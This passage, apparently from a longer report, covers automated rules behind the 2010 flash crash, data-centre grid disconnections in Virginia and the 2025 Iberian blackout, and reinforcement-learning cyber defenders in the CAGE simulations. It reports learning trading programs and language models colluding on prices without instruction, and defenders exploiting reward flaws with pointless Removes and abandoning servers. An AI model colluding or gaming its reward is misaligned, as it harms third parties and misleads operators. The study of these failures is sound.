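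s = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k)s], which gives s = 900 / [1 − 0.09(1 + k)].

| Resales of each contract (k) | Further sales triggered by each sale | Steady selling rate per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,957 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 4,737 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90,000 |
| 11 | 1.08 | none: sales keep growing |

With five resales, the program sells about twice as fast as with none. With ten, the rate would in theory level off, but the program would sell its 75,000 contracts long before then. Above about ten, every sale triggers more than one further sale, and the rate grows without limit.

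The real value of k is unknown. Many of the 27,000 contracts traded for a net gain of 200 did not come from the program, so those figures are weak evidence that k was huge. The calculation also assumes that the program always met its target, but the exchange, CME Group (2010), told the regulators that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. One possible reason is the delay in the rule. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. Some of the program's orders may also have waited for a buyer at a set price. In either case, the loop was weaker during the worst of the fall than the table implies.

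Albert Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, nevertheless writes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the hot-potato trading made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group's main objection was that the order was too small to have had such a large effect. It made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the seller executed more than half of it while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but its figures agree with the regulators'. The comparison with total volume is less convincing because it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the selling program, that volume measures demand.

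Counting only the investors who were building up a position is more useful. According to the CFTC and SEC, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while the buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded this gap of about 30,000. Without the program, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales if the same buyers had still come, but some probably came only because the price had fallen.

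The size of the order does not explain the size of the fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a formula calibrated on about 400,000 orders in American shares to estimate how far the sale should have moved the price. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. The formula does not account for how fast an investor sells or how fragile the market is at the time, and Kyle and Obizhaeva think the unusual speed of this sale may have made the effect larger.

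Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who were obvious suspects, did not significantly change how they traded while prices were falling on 6 May. They had records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classified 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. They then compared how the group's holdings changed with price from second to second. On all four days, the group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. A slower group of intermediaries did change its behaviour.

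Kirilenko and colleagues therefore give little support to the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or panicked. The programs still added to the selling on 6 May, because they passed on their contracts quickly, as they did every day. Selling an unwanted position was close to a best response for each trader, since holding it in a falling market would have cost money. In Kyle's view, their holdings were too small to cause or prevent the crash.

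Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets failed shortly before the steepest fall, as Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue in a separate paper also called *The Flash Crash*. Normally an arbitrageur buys from a large seller in one market and resells in another, which connects the seller with buyers in other markets. Without arbitrage, the seller can reach only local buyers. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) offers as evidence that prices of the same shares on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash. Its abstract calls the evidence "suggestive". The price gaps could also have been an early symptom of whatever caused the crash.

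The rule cost the program's owner money. At the worst point, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than SPY, although both track the same index, and the program kept selling E-minis. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the company lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at such prices, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value.

Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, became a suspect five years after the crash. On the day of the crash he was *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Other traders and their programs treat waiting sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. Sarao's program placed large sell orders and kept changing them so that they would not be filled, and he could profit from the false impression. He attacked other agents' measure of supply without having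 to break into their systems.

A court order described by Hedgeweek found that the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day and that only 81 contracts traded. At times the orders made up 20% to 29% of all waiting offers to sell E-minis. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says that in the civil case he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders and had to pay more than $38 million. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year's home detention after "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

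The regulators' 2010 report could not have cleared Sarao, because investigators had the complete record of orders but did not look for spoofing, as James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the report, told Treasury & Risk (2015). But the timing suggests that Sarao was not the main cause. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, and cancelling sell orders should, if anything, ease the pressure on prices. The CFTC claimed only that two hours of false orders had helped create the conditions for a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's summary of their study, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Their study supports the regulators' emphasis on a large order, badly executed in an unsettled market.

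Most of the factors had been present before without a comparable crash. Sarao had spoofed on other days, the high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern, and Waddell & Reed had previously sold as many contracts over five hours. The difference on 6 May was a sale of this size at this speed, in a market that had already lost more than half its offers to buy. The selling rule therefore looks like the most important error, although it probably would have done much less damage on a calm morning.

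### Pauses and price bands

A price limit would have stopped Waddell & Reed's program early in the fall. It would also have left the company unprotected in the situation it feared, so a seller may have good reasons to ignore the price. Improving one program's rule also leaves other programs unchanged. The alternative is to put limits in the market itself, where they apply to every agent, whatever its goal.

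A *circuit breaker* halts trading after a large price move, and a *price band* blocks trades outside a set range. Neither requires anyone to identify which agent made a mistake. The five-second pause on 6 May is good evidence that a halt can break a feedback loop, because the price began to rise immediately afterwards. But it is only one case, and the price had already fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. American exchanges also had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market, but the day's fall never reached its 10% threshold.

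Within weeks, the SEC announced that the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause in trading any large company's shares if their price moved too sharply. CME Group argued that the pauses must be the same on every exchange, because otherwise trading moves to an exchange that is still open, where there may be few buyers. The SEC banned stub quotes later in 2010.

From 2013, a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the single-share pauses. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes. During normal trading, a share can no longer sell for one cent, as some did in 2010, unless it is already nearly worthless.

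The bands' hardest early test came on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening and the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to its value, but some traded far below it that morning. Arbitrageurs usually close such gaps, but they could not price a fund reliably while some of its shares were not trading. The pauses prevented absurd prices in single shares but made it harder to connect one market with another, the weakness that Menkveld and Yueshen identified in the 2010 crash. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

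The market-wide circuit breaker now halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. The 7% threshold triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. This is weak evidence that the halts calmed traders, because on 12 and 16 March the index closed well below the level at which trading had stopped. The fall also reflected real news about the economy, which a pause in trading cannot change.

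China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. Traders respond to market limits as they do to other rules, and these thresholds were so close together that traders who saw the first halt had a reason to sell before the second. Economists call this a *magnet effect*.

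### Trading programs that learn to collude

Circuit breakers react to sudden price moves, so they don't protect against collusion, which keeps prices slightly wrong all the time. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, but a program can also learn its strategy from the profits it earns, and several such programs may learn to stop competing with each other.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which a few speculators, each a reinforcement-learning program rewarded only for its own profit, receive private information about an asset's value. A speculator that trades heavily on this information earns more at first, but its trades also move the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. The speculators would earn the most in total if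 they all held back. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, yet they learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition.

The programs came to collude in two ways. The first, which they learned in markets with little random trading, was a form of punishment. If the price moved in a way that suggested someone had traded too heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. This resembles an ordinary cartel, and it works only if the programs can tell from the price who is cheating.

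The second way requires no punishment and works even when prices are very noisy. Suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, but luck can add or subtract 5. A program that tries heavy trading and gets 15 will try it again, and further results will bring its estimate back to 10. If the first result is 5, the program switches to cautious trading and may never correct its estimate. Bad luck therefore distorts the program's estimates for longer than good luck does, and it affects heavy trading most because larger orders magnify gains and losses. Programs that learn in the same way end up with the same bias, and this shared error happens to be profitable for them.

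Laws against collusion usually require some kind of agreement, and a regulator would find none here. As with the German petrol stations, it would also be hard to fault the specification, because the harm fell on third parties, who traded at less accurate prices. In a simulation, researchers can at least inspect directly what the programs learned. However, these were simple learning programs that trained for a very long time in a small, stable market. The experiment shows that such collusion is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is on real exchanges.

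Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing sellers of goods. The models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, again without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high the prices went. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) put models into a simulated stock market instead and found that they followed their assigned strategies consistently. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead many models to trade in the same direction at once. A badly worded prompt, copied across many firms, could have an effect like that of the 9% rule without any single order as large as Waddell & Reed's.

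## Data centres that left the power grid together, Virginia 2024

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a short circuit on a power line in Virginia led many data centres to switch to backup power within seconds of each other. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than most nuclear reactors produce, and the grid's operators had no warning. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review*, published in January 2025. Like the trading firms whose systems all paused during the 2010 crash, each data centre followed a rule that made sense for its owner.

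### Why supply and demand must match

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Generators on the American grid turn in step, at a speed that makes the current alternate 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. If customers suddenly use less, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Too large a change in either direction can damage equipment, so generators disconnect to prevent this, which may make the imbalance worse.

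Voltage, roughly the pressure that drives the current, also rises when demand disappears, because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station but, according to NERC, had not prepared for losing this much demand at once.

Data centre owners worry about voltage dips. When lightning strikes a power line or a tree touches it, voltage in the area drops for a few hundredths of a second until switches isolate the line. Computers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to these dips, so data centres have *uninterruptible power supplies*, which take over instantly.

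Most of these supplies use batteries, in large units of 2 to 5 MW or small ones of 3 to 4 kW, one per rack of computers. The batteries last only long enough to cover a voltage dip or keep the computers running until a backup generator starts. Once the voltage recovers, the computers draw power from the grid again, so the grid loses their demand only briefly. Another type stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts. A site with this type usually stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand.

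Some data centres also count the dips. Typically, if the equipment detects three within a minute, it moves the whole load to backup power until a person reconnects it to the grid. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation. NERC does not explain the rule, but it probably exists because three dips in a minute suggest that something is wrong with the grid, and because repeated switching may leave the batteries low when a real power cut comes.

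### Six dips in 82 seconds

A lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230,000-volt line and left a permanent short circuit. Most short circuits on overhead lines clear quickly, so the automatic switches at both ends of the line cut the power and then reconnect it. These were set to reconnect three times. Both ends did so together at first and then separately, and each time the short circuit caused another dip in voltage.

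The table uses NERC's recorded times. The last column shows what a counter looking back over 60 seconds would have registered.

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reconnect | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | One end reconnects | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | The other end reconnects | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
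| 5 | The first end tries again | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | The other end tries again | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the dips, but they lasted only about a third of a second in total. Battery systems without a counter could have powered the data centres through each dip and then returned them to the grid. When the counters reached three at the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at once and did not return for hours.

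The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise had put the grid at risk. The data centres were reconnected smoothly, although NERC warned that a large load returning too fast could cause a second imbalance.

All the utility's protective equipment worked as intended. It detected each fault and isolated the line, and it did not disconnect any data centre. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between two automatic rules, one for reconnecting the line and one for counting dips. Changing either rule would have prevented most of the loss. If the counters had acted only on a fifth dip within a minute, they would never have triggered. If the second reconnection attempt had come a little over a minute after the first dip,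 with later attempts delayed by the same amount, no minute would have contained more than two dips. However, that delay would also keep a line with a brief fault out of service longer. NERC recommended that grid companies take data centres into account when they set up automatic reconnection.

### What each site's goal left out

The owners wanted to keep their computers running, and the counting rule helped them do that. A site that left the grid at the third dip avoided the next three and ran on its own generators while the grid company dealt with the line. POWER Magazine points out that a data centre's own event log does not show the grid's difficulties as a problem.

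The rule was misspecified for the grid's needs, and arguably for the owners' too, since they also need a stable grid. But no owner could have noticed this by watching one site. If the rise in frequency was proportional to the lost demand, a single 50 MW site disconnecting alone would have raised the frequency by less than 0.002 Hz. The fishing fleets in Manheim's example had the same difficulty, because only their combined catch did harm.

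An owner who understood the danger would still have had little reason to change the rule. One site's departure does the grid no harm if the others stay connected, and one site that stays can do very little to help if all the others leave. In both cases, an owner who cares mainly about their own computers does best by leaving.

The sites also made the same error. NERC found many variations in equipment and settings, but the typical limit was three dips in a minute, and counters with the same setting on the same part of the grid reach their limit at the same moment. If the limits had ranged from two dips to six, the load would have left the grid in smaller steps, or some of it would have stayed.

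Equipment can also meet an older industry standard, the ITIC curve, and still disconnect from the grid during an ordinary fault. The curve, named after the Information Technology Industry Council, shows how large a voltage disturbance computer equipment should tolerate, and for how long. ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements*, a presentation by an association of grid engineers, notes that the curve was never meant to keep large sites connected to the grid.

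### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 event caused no lasting harm, but *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports two more like it in the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion. The article comes from PJM Inside Lines, the news site of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. On 17 February 2025, about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW left, which was nearly 4% of all the demand PJM was serving and the largest such loss in its history.

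The 2026 event began with a mechanical failure on another 230,000-volt line. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. The two groups add up to more than the net drop, perhaps because some load had already come back. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 the standard allows.

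In 2026 the first group's departure created the condition that drove out the second. The 2024 event had no such feedback loop, because the dips came from the line and the data centres' departure did not cause more of them. The first group in 2026 also left when the line failed, without waiting for a series of reconnection attempts, so a ban on counting dips would probably not have been enough. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the sites were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

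### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal suffered a much worse cascade on 28 April 2025, when power plants in Spain began to disconnect at 12:32. About 90 seconds later, both countries' mainland grids had collapsed. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all of the demand in both countries. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

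ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout on the continental European grid in which generators disconnected one after another while the voltage rose. Generators have protective equipment that disconnects them if the voltage gets too high, because overvoltage can ruin them. But many generators help to hold the voltage down, and losing their output leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. Each disconnection can therefore raise the voltage for the remaining plants, much as the first group of data centres to disconnect in Virginia did for the second. Unlike in Virginia, the frequency falls, because the grid is losing supply rather than demand.

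It is hard to say precisely how much the generators' own settings contributed to the blackout. ENTSO-E (2026), announcing the panel's final report, describes a combination of many interacting factors, including oscillations (swings in power and voltage across the grid), gaps in voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* names protection settings as one of three systemic failures in the report, alongside voltage control and operators' poor view of small generators, such as rooftop solar panels. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the system's inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor.

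The plants' disconnection settings seem to have mattered most in spreading the failure. A plant set to disconnect at a slightly high voltage does no harm while the grid keeps its voltage steady, but on 28 April the grid's voltage was not steady. More tolerant settings might have given operators time to act, but they would not have lowered the voltage, and a plant that stays connected through a real overvoltage may be damaged. The blackout is therefore weaker evidence than the Virginia event that a wrong rule is dangerous. In Virginia the grid was healthy apart from one line, and the data centres' settings account for nearly all of the lost demand.

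Digital Substation interprets the report to mean that voltage management failed and no single technology was at fault. Some politicians and commentators blamed Spain's reliance on wind and solar power.

### Rules for staying connected

The usual remedy is a *ride-through* rule, which requires equipment to stay connected through disturbances of a stated size and length. Wind and solar plants needed such a rule first, because their electronics used to disconnect them during minor faults. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. A mandatory national standard followed, and *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that a revised version passed its final ballot that August.

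Texas has gone furthest in requiring data centres to stay connected during faults. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had found many cases since October 2022 in which large computing sites dropped off the grid during ordinary faults. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out the rule, which the state's utility commission approved on 9 July 2026 and which took effect on 1 August. In September, PJM drafted a similar rule for its own region in *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026). The table shows how long a site must stay connected at each voltage.

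| Voltage, as a share of normal | Texas rule | PJM's September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect | May disconnect |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

The longest dip in Virginia in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, less than half the shortest time in the table. Both rules let a site draw less power during a deep dip, so it can still use its batteries. However, it must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Cooling equipment may switch off if the voltage falls below 35%.

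A limit on single dips would not have stopped the dip counters from disconnecting sites in 2024, since each dip was short enough to fall within the limit. PJM's draft therefore bans schemes that disconnect a site only because of the number of dips. If the equipment cannot work without such a scheme, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, a minimum that covers the six dips of 2024 but leaves no margin.

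### What the rules cost the owners

ERCOT expects to spend $600,000 to $750,000 a year on extra staff to run its rule. Its report gives no estimate of the owners' costs, which will depend on their equipment. A site with batteries and a counter may need little more than new settings. But a site with flywheels and diesel engines that someone has to switch back by hand cannot return to grid power within two seconds, so its owner would have to change the controls or replace the system. Owners also lose some protection, because their batteries must work through more dips and may have less charge left if the power then fails completely.

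If a site in Texas does not ride through a frequency disturbance, the owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out. In the meantime, ERCOT can order it off the grid if the site poses an imminent risk.

Owners objected to both the content of the Texas rule and the way ERCOT made it. Writing for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, Poursoltan (2026) opposed adopting it quickly in *NOGRR Comments* and asked for engineers from both sides to compare several possible solutions. Others doubted that suitable equipment was available. An association of industrial power users wanted to replace the word "requirements" with "guidance", arguing that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers. E&E News reported in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that the dispute could end in court.

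The engineering objection has some merit, since a badly chosen limit could make a site less reliable without helping the grid much. Guidance alone is harder to defend, because a voluntary limit leaves each owner with the same reasons to disconnect as before. An owner who complies also bears the burden of a limit that benefits every customer.

The Texas rule also exempts most existing sites. A data centre that was drawing power by 14 November 2025 does not have to comply unless it makes a major modification. Many sites that had signed their connection agreements and arranged funding by then are also exempt. The exemption spares owners an expensive refit but leaves in place the equipment that caused the earlier losses.

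### What American regulators had required by December 2026

In its January 2025 review of the Virginia event, NERC made recommendations and asked whether large power users should come under its standards at all. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a Level 3 alert issued on 4 May 2026, set out essential actions on large computing loads. The alert applies to the companies that plan and run the grid, which NERC already regulates, and not directly to data centres. The actions include obtaining each site's protection settings and studying how the site would respond to a fault, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). If Virginia's grid operators had had those settings in 2024, they could have predicted what a third dip would do.

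The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, then issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). This order of 16 July required NERC to file its first mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next set by 1 March 2027. The largest loss in Virginia came six days after the order.

The first standards had passed their final ballot by October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A PJM engineer told the operating committee in August that this first set would not include ride-through limits, which NERC expects to add in 2027.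 A draft NERC paper described in Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* suggests the Texas rule as a starting point.

In June, FERC told PJM that PJM's tariff, the rulebook for using its grid, lacked ride-through requirements for large loads. Without waiting for NERC, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve some, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports. They would take effect on 16 January 2027 and, unlike the Texas rule, would cover existing sites, which would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

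At the start of December 2026, Texas had a ride-through rule in force for new data centres. Virginia, where the largest losses had occurred, was waiting for FERC to decide on PJM's proposal. No national ride-through standard applied to data centres.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The counters in Virginia followed simple fixed rules and did not use AI. Operators of power plants, waterworks and factories are now considering AI for some of the same work, such as predicting equipment failures or adjusting a process. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on using AI safely in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

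The guidance has four principles. Owners should understand the particular risks of AI and train their staff in them. They should check that there is a good case for using AI in a process, considering what data it needs and how much they would depend on the vendor. They should set up governance and keep testing the models. They should build in human oversight and ways to fail safely, and include the AI in their incident response plans.

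An owner who applied these principles to one site at a time could still approve a rule like the three-dip counter. The counter was easy to understand, there was a good case for it, and it failed safely by disconnecting the site from the grid. To find the flaw, the owner would have had to ask what happens when every neighbouring site disconnects at the same moment, and would have needed the neighbours' settings to answer.

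## Software agents that defend a computer network

An intruder who breaks into one computer on a company's network can reach others within minutes. Companies already use *playbooks*, programs that automatically disconnect or wipe a machine when it shows a known sign of attack. Playbooks follow fixed rules, and researchers hope to replace them with software that learns how to respond. An attacker may study this software and look for mistakes in how it responds.

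In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence about such defenders comes from simulators. The most widely used simulators come from the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions to build the best defender.

### What the defender observes and can do

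*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge in detail. The challenge simulates a factory's network of 13 computers. Five are ordinary users' machines, four form an enterprise section (three servers and the defender's machine), and four form an operational section, which includes the server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine, which the defender cannot win back, and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

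To take over another machine, the attacker must find it, learn which services it runs and exploit a weakness in one of them. This usually gives the attacker only an ordinary user's access, so full control takes a further step.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), the defender receives 52 bits of information at each step, four for each computer. Some of this information is misleading, because ordinary activity sets off false alarms and some attacks set off no alarm. The defender then chooses one of 145 actions, most of which combine a type of action with a target. It can do nothing, watch the whole network, analyse one computer closely, or set up a decoy, which is a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. The *Remove* action evicts an attacker who has only limited access. *Restore* returns a computer to a known good state and evicts any attacker,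 but it interrupts the computer's work.

The defender learns by playing the simulation repeatedly and receiving a numerical reward after each step. Bates and colleagues trained each defender for 2.5 million steps on this network, in games of 100 steps. Training on real machines would be far too slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a small virtual network on which one game took 20 to 30 minutes. At 20 minutes each, a million games played one after another would take 38 years.

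The attackers in the challenge follow scripts. One, called B-line, starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Another, Meander, has to explore and tries to take over every machine in one section before moving to the next. A third does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

### What the reward counts

The defender in this challenge loses points at every step for the following.

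| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The attacker fully controls a user's machine or an ordinary operational machine | 0.1 for each |
| The attacker fully controls a server | 1 for each |
| The defender uses Restore | 1 |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 |

The reward is R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d. Here h is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control, and s is the number of servers under the attacker's full control. The value of r is 1 if the defender used Restore, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker always holds one machine, so a perfect game scores 0.

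The organisers wanted the defender to keep the attacker out and keep the network working. In the formula, only the penalties for disruption and for using Restore protect normal work. Using Remove carries no penalty, even on a healthy machine.

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, tracked the entries that finished first and third. About 56% of the winner's actions were Removes, which can end an attacker's limited access to a machine. Only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine where the attacker had that limited access, so roughly one Remove in 200 could have achieved anything. Rice and colleagues point out that on a real network, removing a process has drawbacks whether or not the machine is infected. An operator would not want a program that used more than half its actions on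 pointless removals, but under this reward they were as good as doing nothing and occasionally better.

Both entries also overused Restore. In 65% to 70% of cases the attacker had only limited access to the machine, so Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. Perhaps the defenders could not tell which kind of access the attacker had, so they chose the action that always works.

The reward also sets a low penalty for abandoning users' machines. One Restore carries the same penalty as leaving such a machine under the attacker's control for ten steps. If the attacker usually retakes the machine sooner than that, the direct penalties favour giving it up. Bates and colleagues list this trade-off as a bias in the reward because the attacker's route to the operational server starts from users' machines. They also object that the penalty is the same for losing an enterprise server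 as for losing the operational server, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to disrupting the factory.

### Simpler rewards

A reward with fewer numbers might avoid some of these biases. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) tested this in *Less is more?*, using a more abstract simulator with a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker struck in 90% of steps and always succeeded. A *dense* reward subtracted a point for every compromised machine at each step. A *sparse* reward gave one point when no machine was compromised and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared the two rewards by counting compromised machines, including any that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step.

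With 50 machines and the attacker moving first in each step, defenders trained with the sparse reward averaged 0.9 compromised machines, the lowest possible figure, while those trained with the dense reward averaged 7.68. When the defender moved first, the dense reward did better on networks of ten or more machines, with an average of 8.30 against 12.68 at the largest size. The network could then be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker happened to do nothing, so defenders received the sparse reward too rarely to learn from it. When the defender could also place decoys, the sparse reward again did better, with an average of 1.36 against 8.42 for the dense reward.

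In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues extended the comparison to the CAGE 2 network, with B-line as the attacker. The table gives averages for a 100-step game.

| Reward used in training | Disruptions of the operational server | Times the attacker gained full control of the operational server | Of enterprise servers | Of users' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 | 4.20 |
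| +1 when the attacker has gained no further machine | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 20.64 |
| −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Both of these sparse rewards | 2.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 | 22.16 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward almost always prevented disruption, but they let the attacker into the enterprise servers about 22 times a game and spent 57 of the 100 steps restoring those servers. Bates and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect the operational server above all else may be to give up the enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck there. They call this strategy "untenable" for real-world defence. A company that kept customer records on an enterprise server could lose them the first time the attacker got in.

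However, the standard reward does not favour this behaviour as strongly as the table suggests. These defenders lost about 99 points a game, while the best competition entries lost between 11 and 14 against the same attacker over the same number of steps. Constant restoring therefore scores poorly, and it looks like a failure of training as much as of the reward.

The +1 reward kept the attacker mostly on users' machines, where it could do the least harm. An operator who cared only about disruptions and enterprise servers would prefer this reward unless one disruption was at least as bad as about 80 enterprise server takeovers. But the average number of compromised machines fell only from 1.41 to 1.29. In the worst 5% of cases, the average was 3.11 with the +1 reward and 2.02 with the standard reward.

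The reward that penalised only disruption, the event the operator most fears, produced the most disruptions. Bates and colleagues explain that as such a defender improves, it incurs the penalty less often and has less to learn from. A reward can therefore express a sensible goal and still train a bad defender. The researchers recommend sparse rewards that the defender can earn often, and tests that measure the state of the network directly instead of relying on the training score.

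### Attackers that the defender has not met

Kiely and colleagues note that a defender trained against one attacker does badly against others, while one trained against several is weaker against each than a specialist. The most successful entrants often trained specialists and added a selector to identify the attacker and choose which specialist to use. This works as long as the attacker is one the designers expected.

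Wolk and colleagues, whose best entry took second place, tested their six defenders against a slightly altered Meander. The original script never returns to a machine it has taken, even if the defender has since retaken it. The altered script picks any known machine at random, so it wastes moves on machines it already holds. Simple untrained defenders did better against the altered script, but five of the six trained ones lost 11% to 65% more points than before. The sixth, which had scored lowest of the six in the competition, improved by 27%. The added losses were modest in absolute terms. The best defender lost 27 points instead of 19, while a defender that did nothing lost 794.

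Changes to the network did more harm. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers, the total losses of their two best defenders roughly tripled, probably because the decoys the defenders had learned to use no longer suited the servers.

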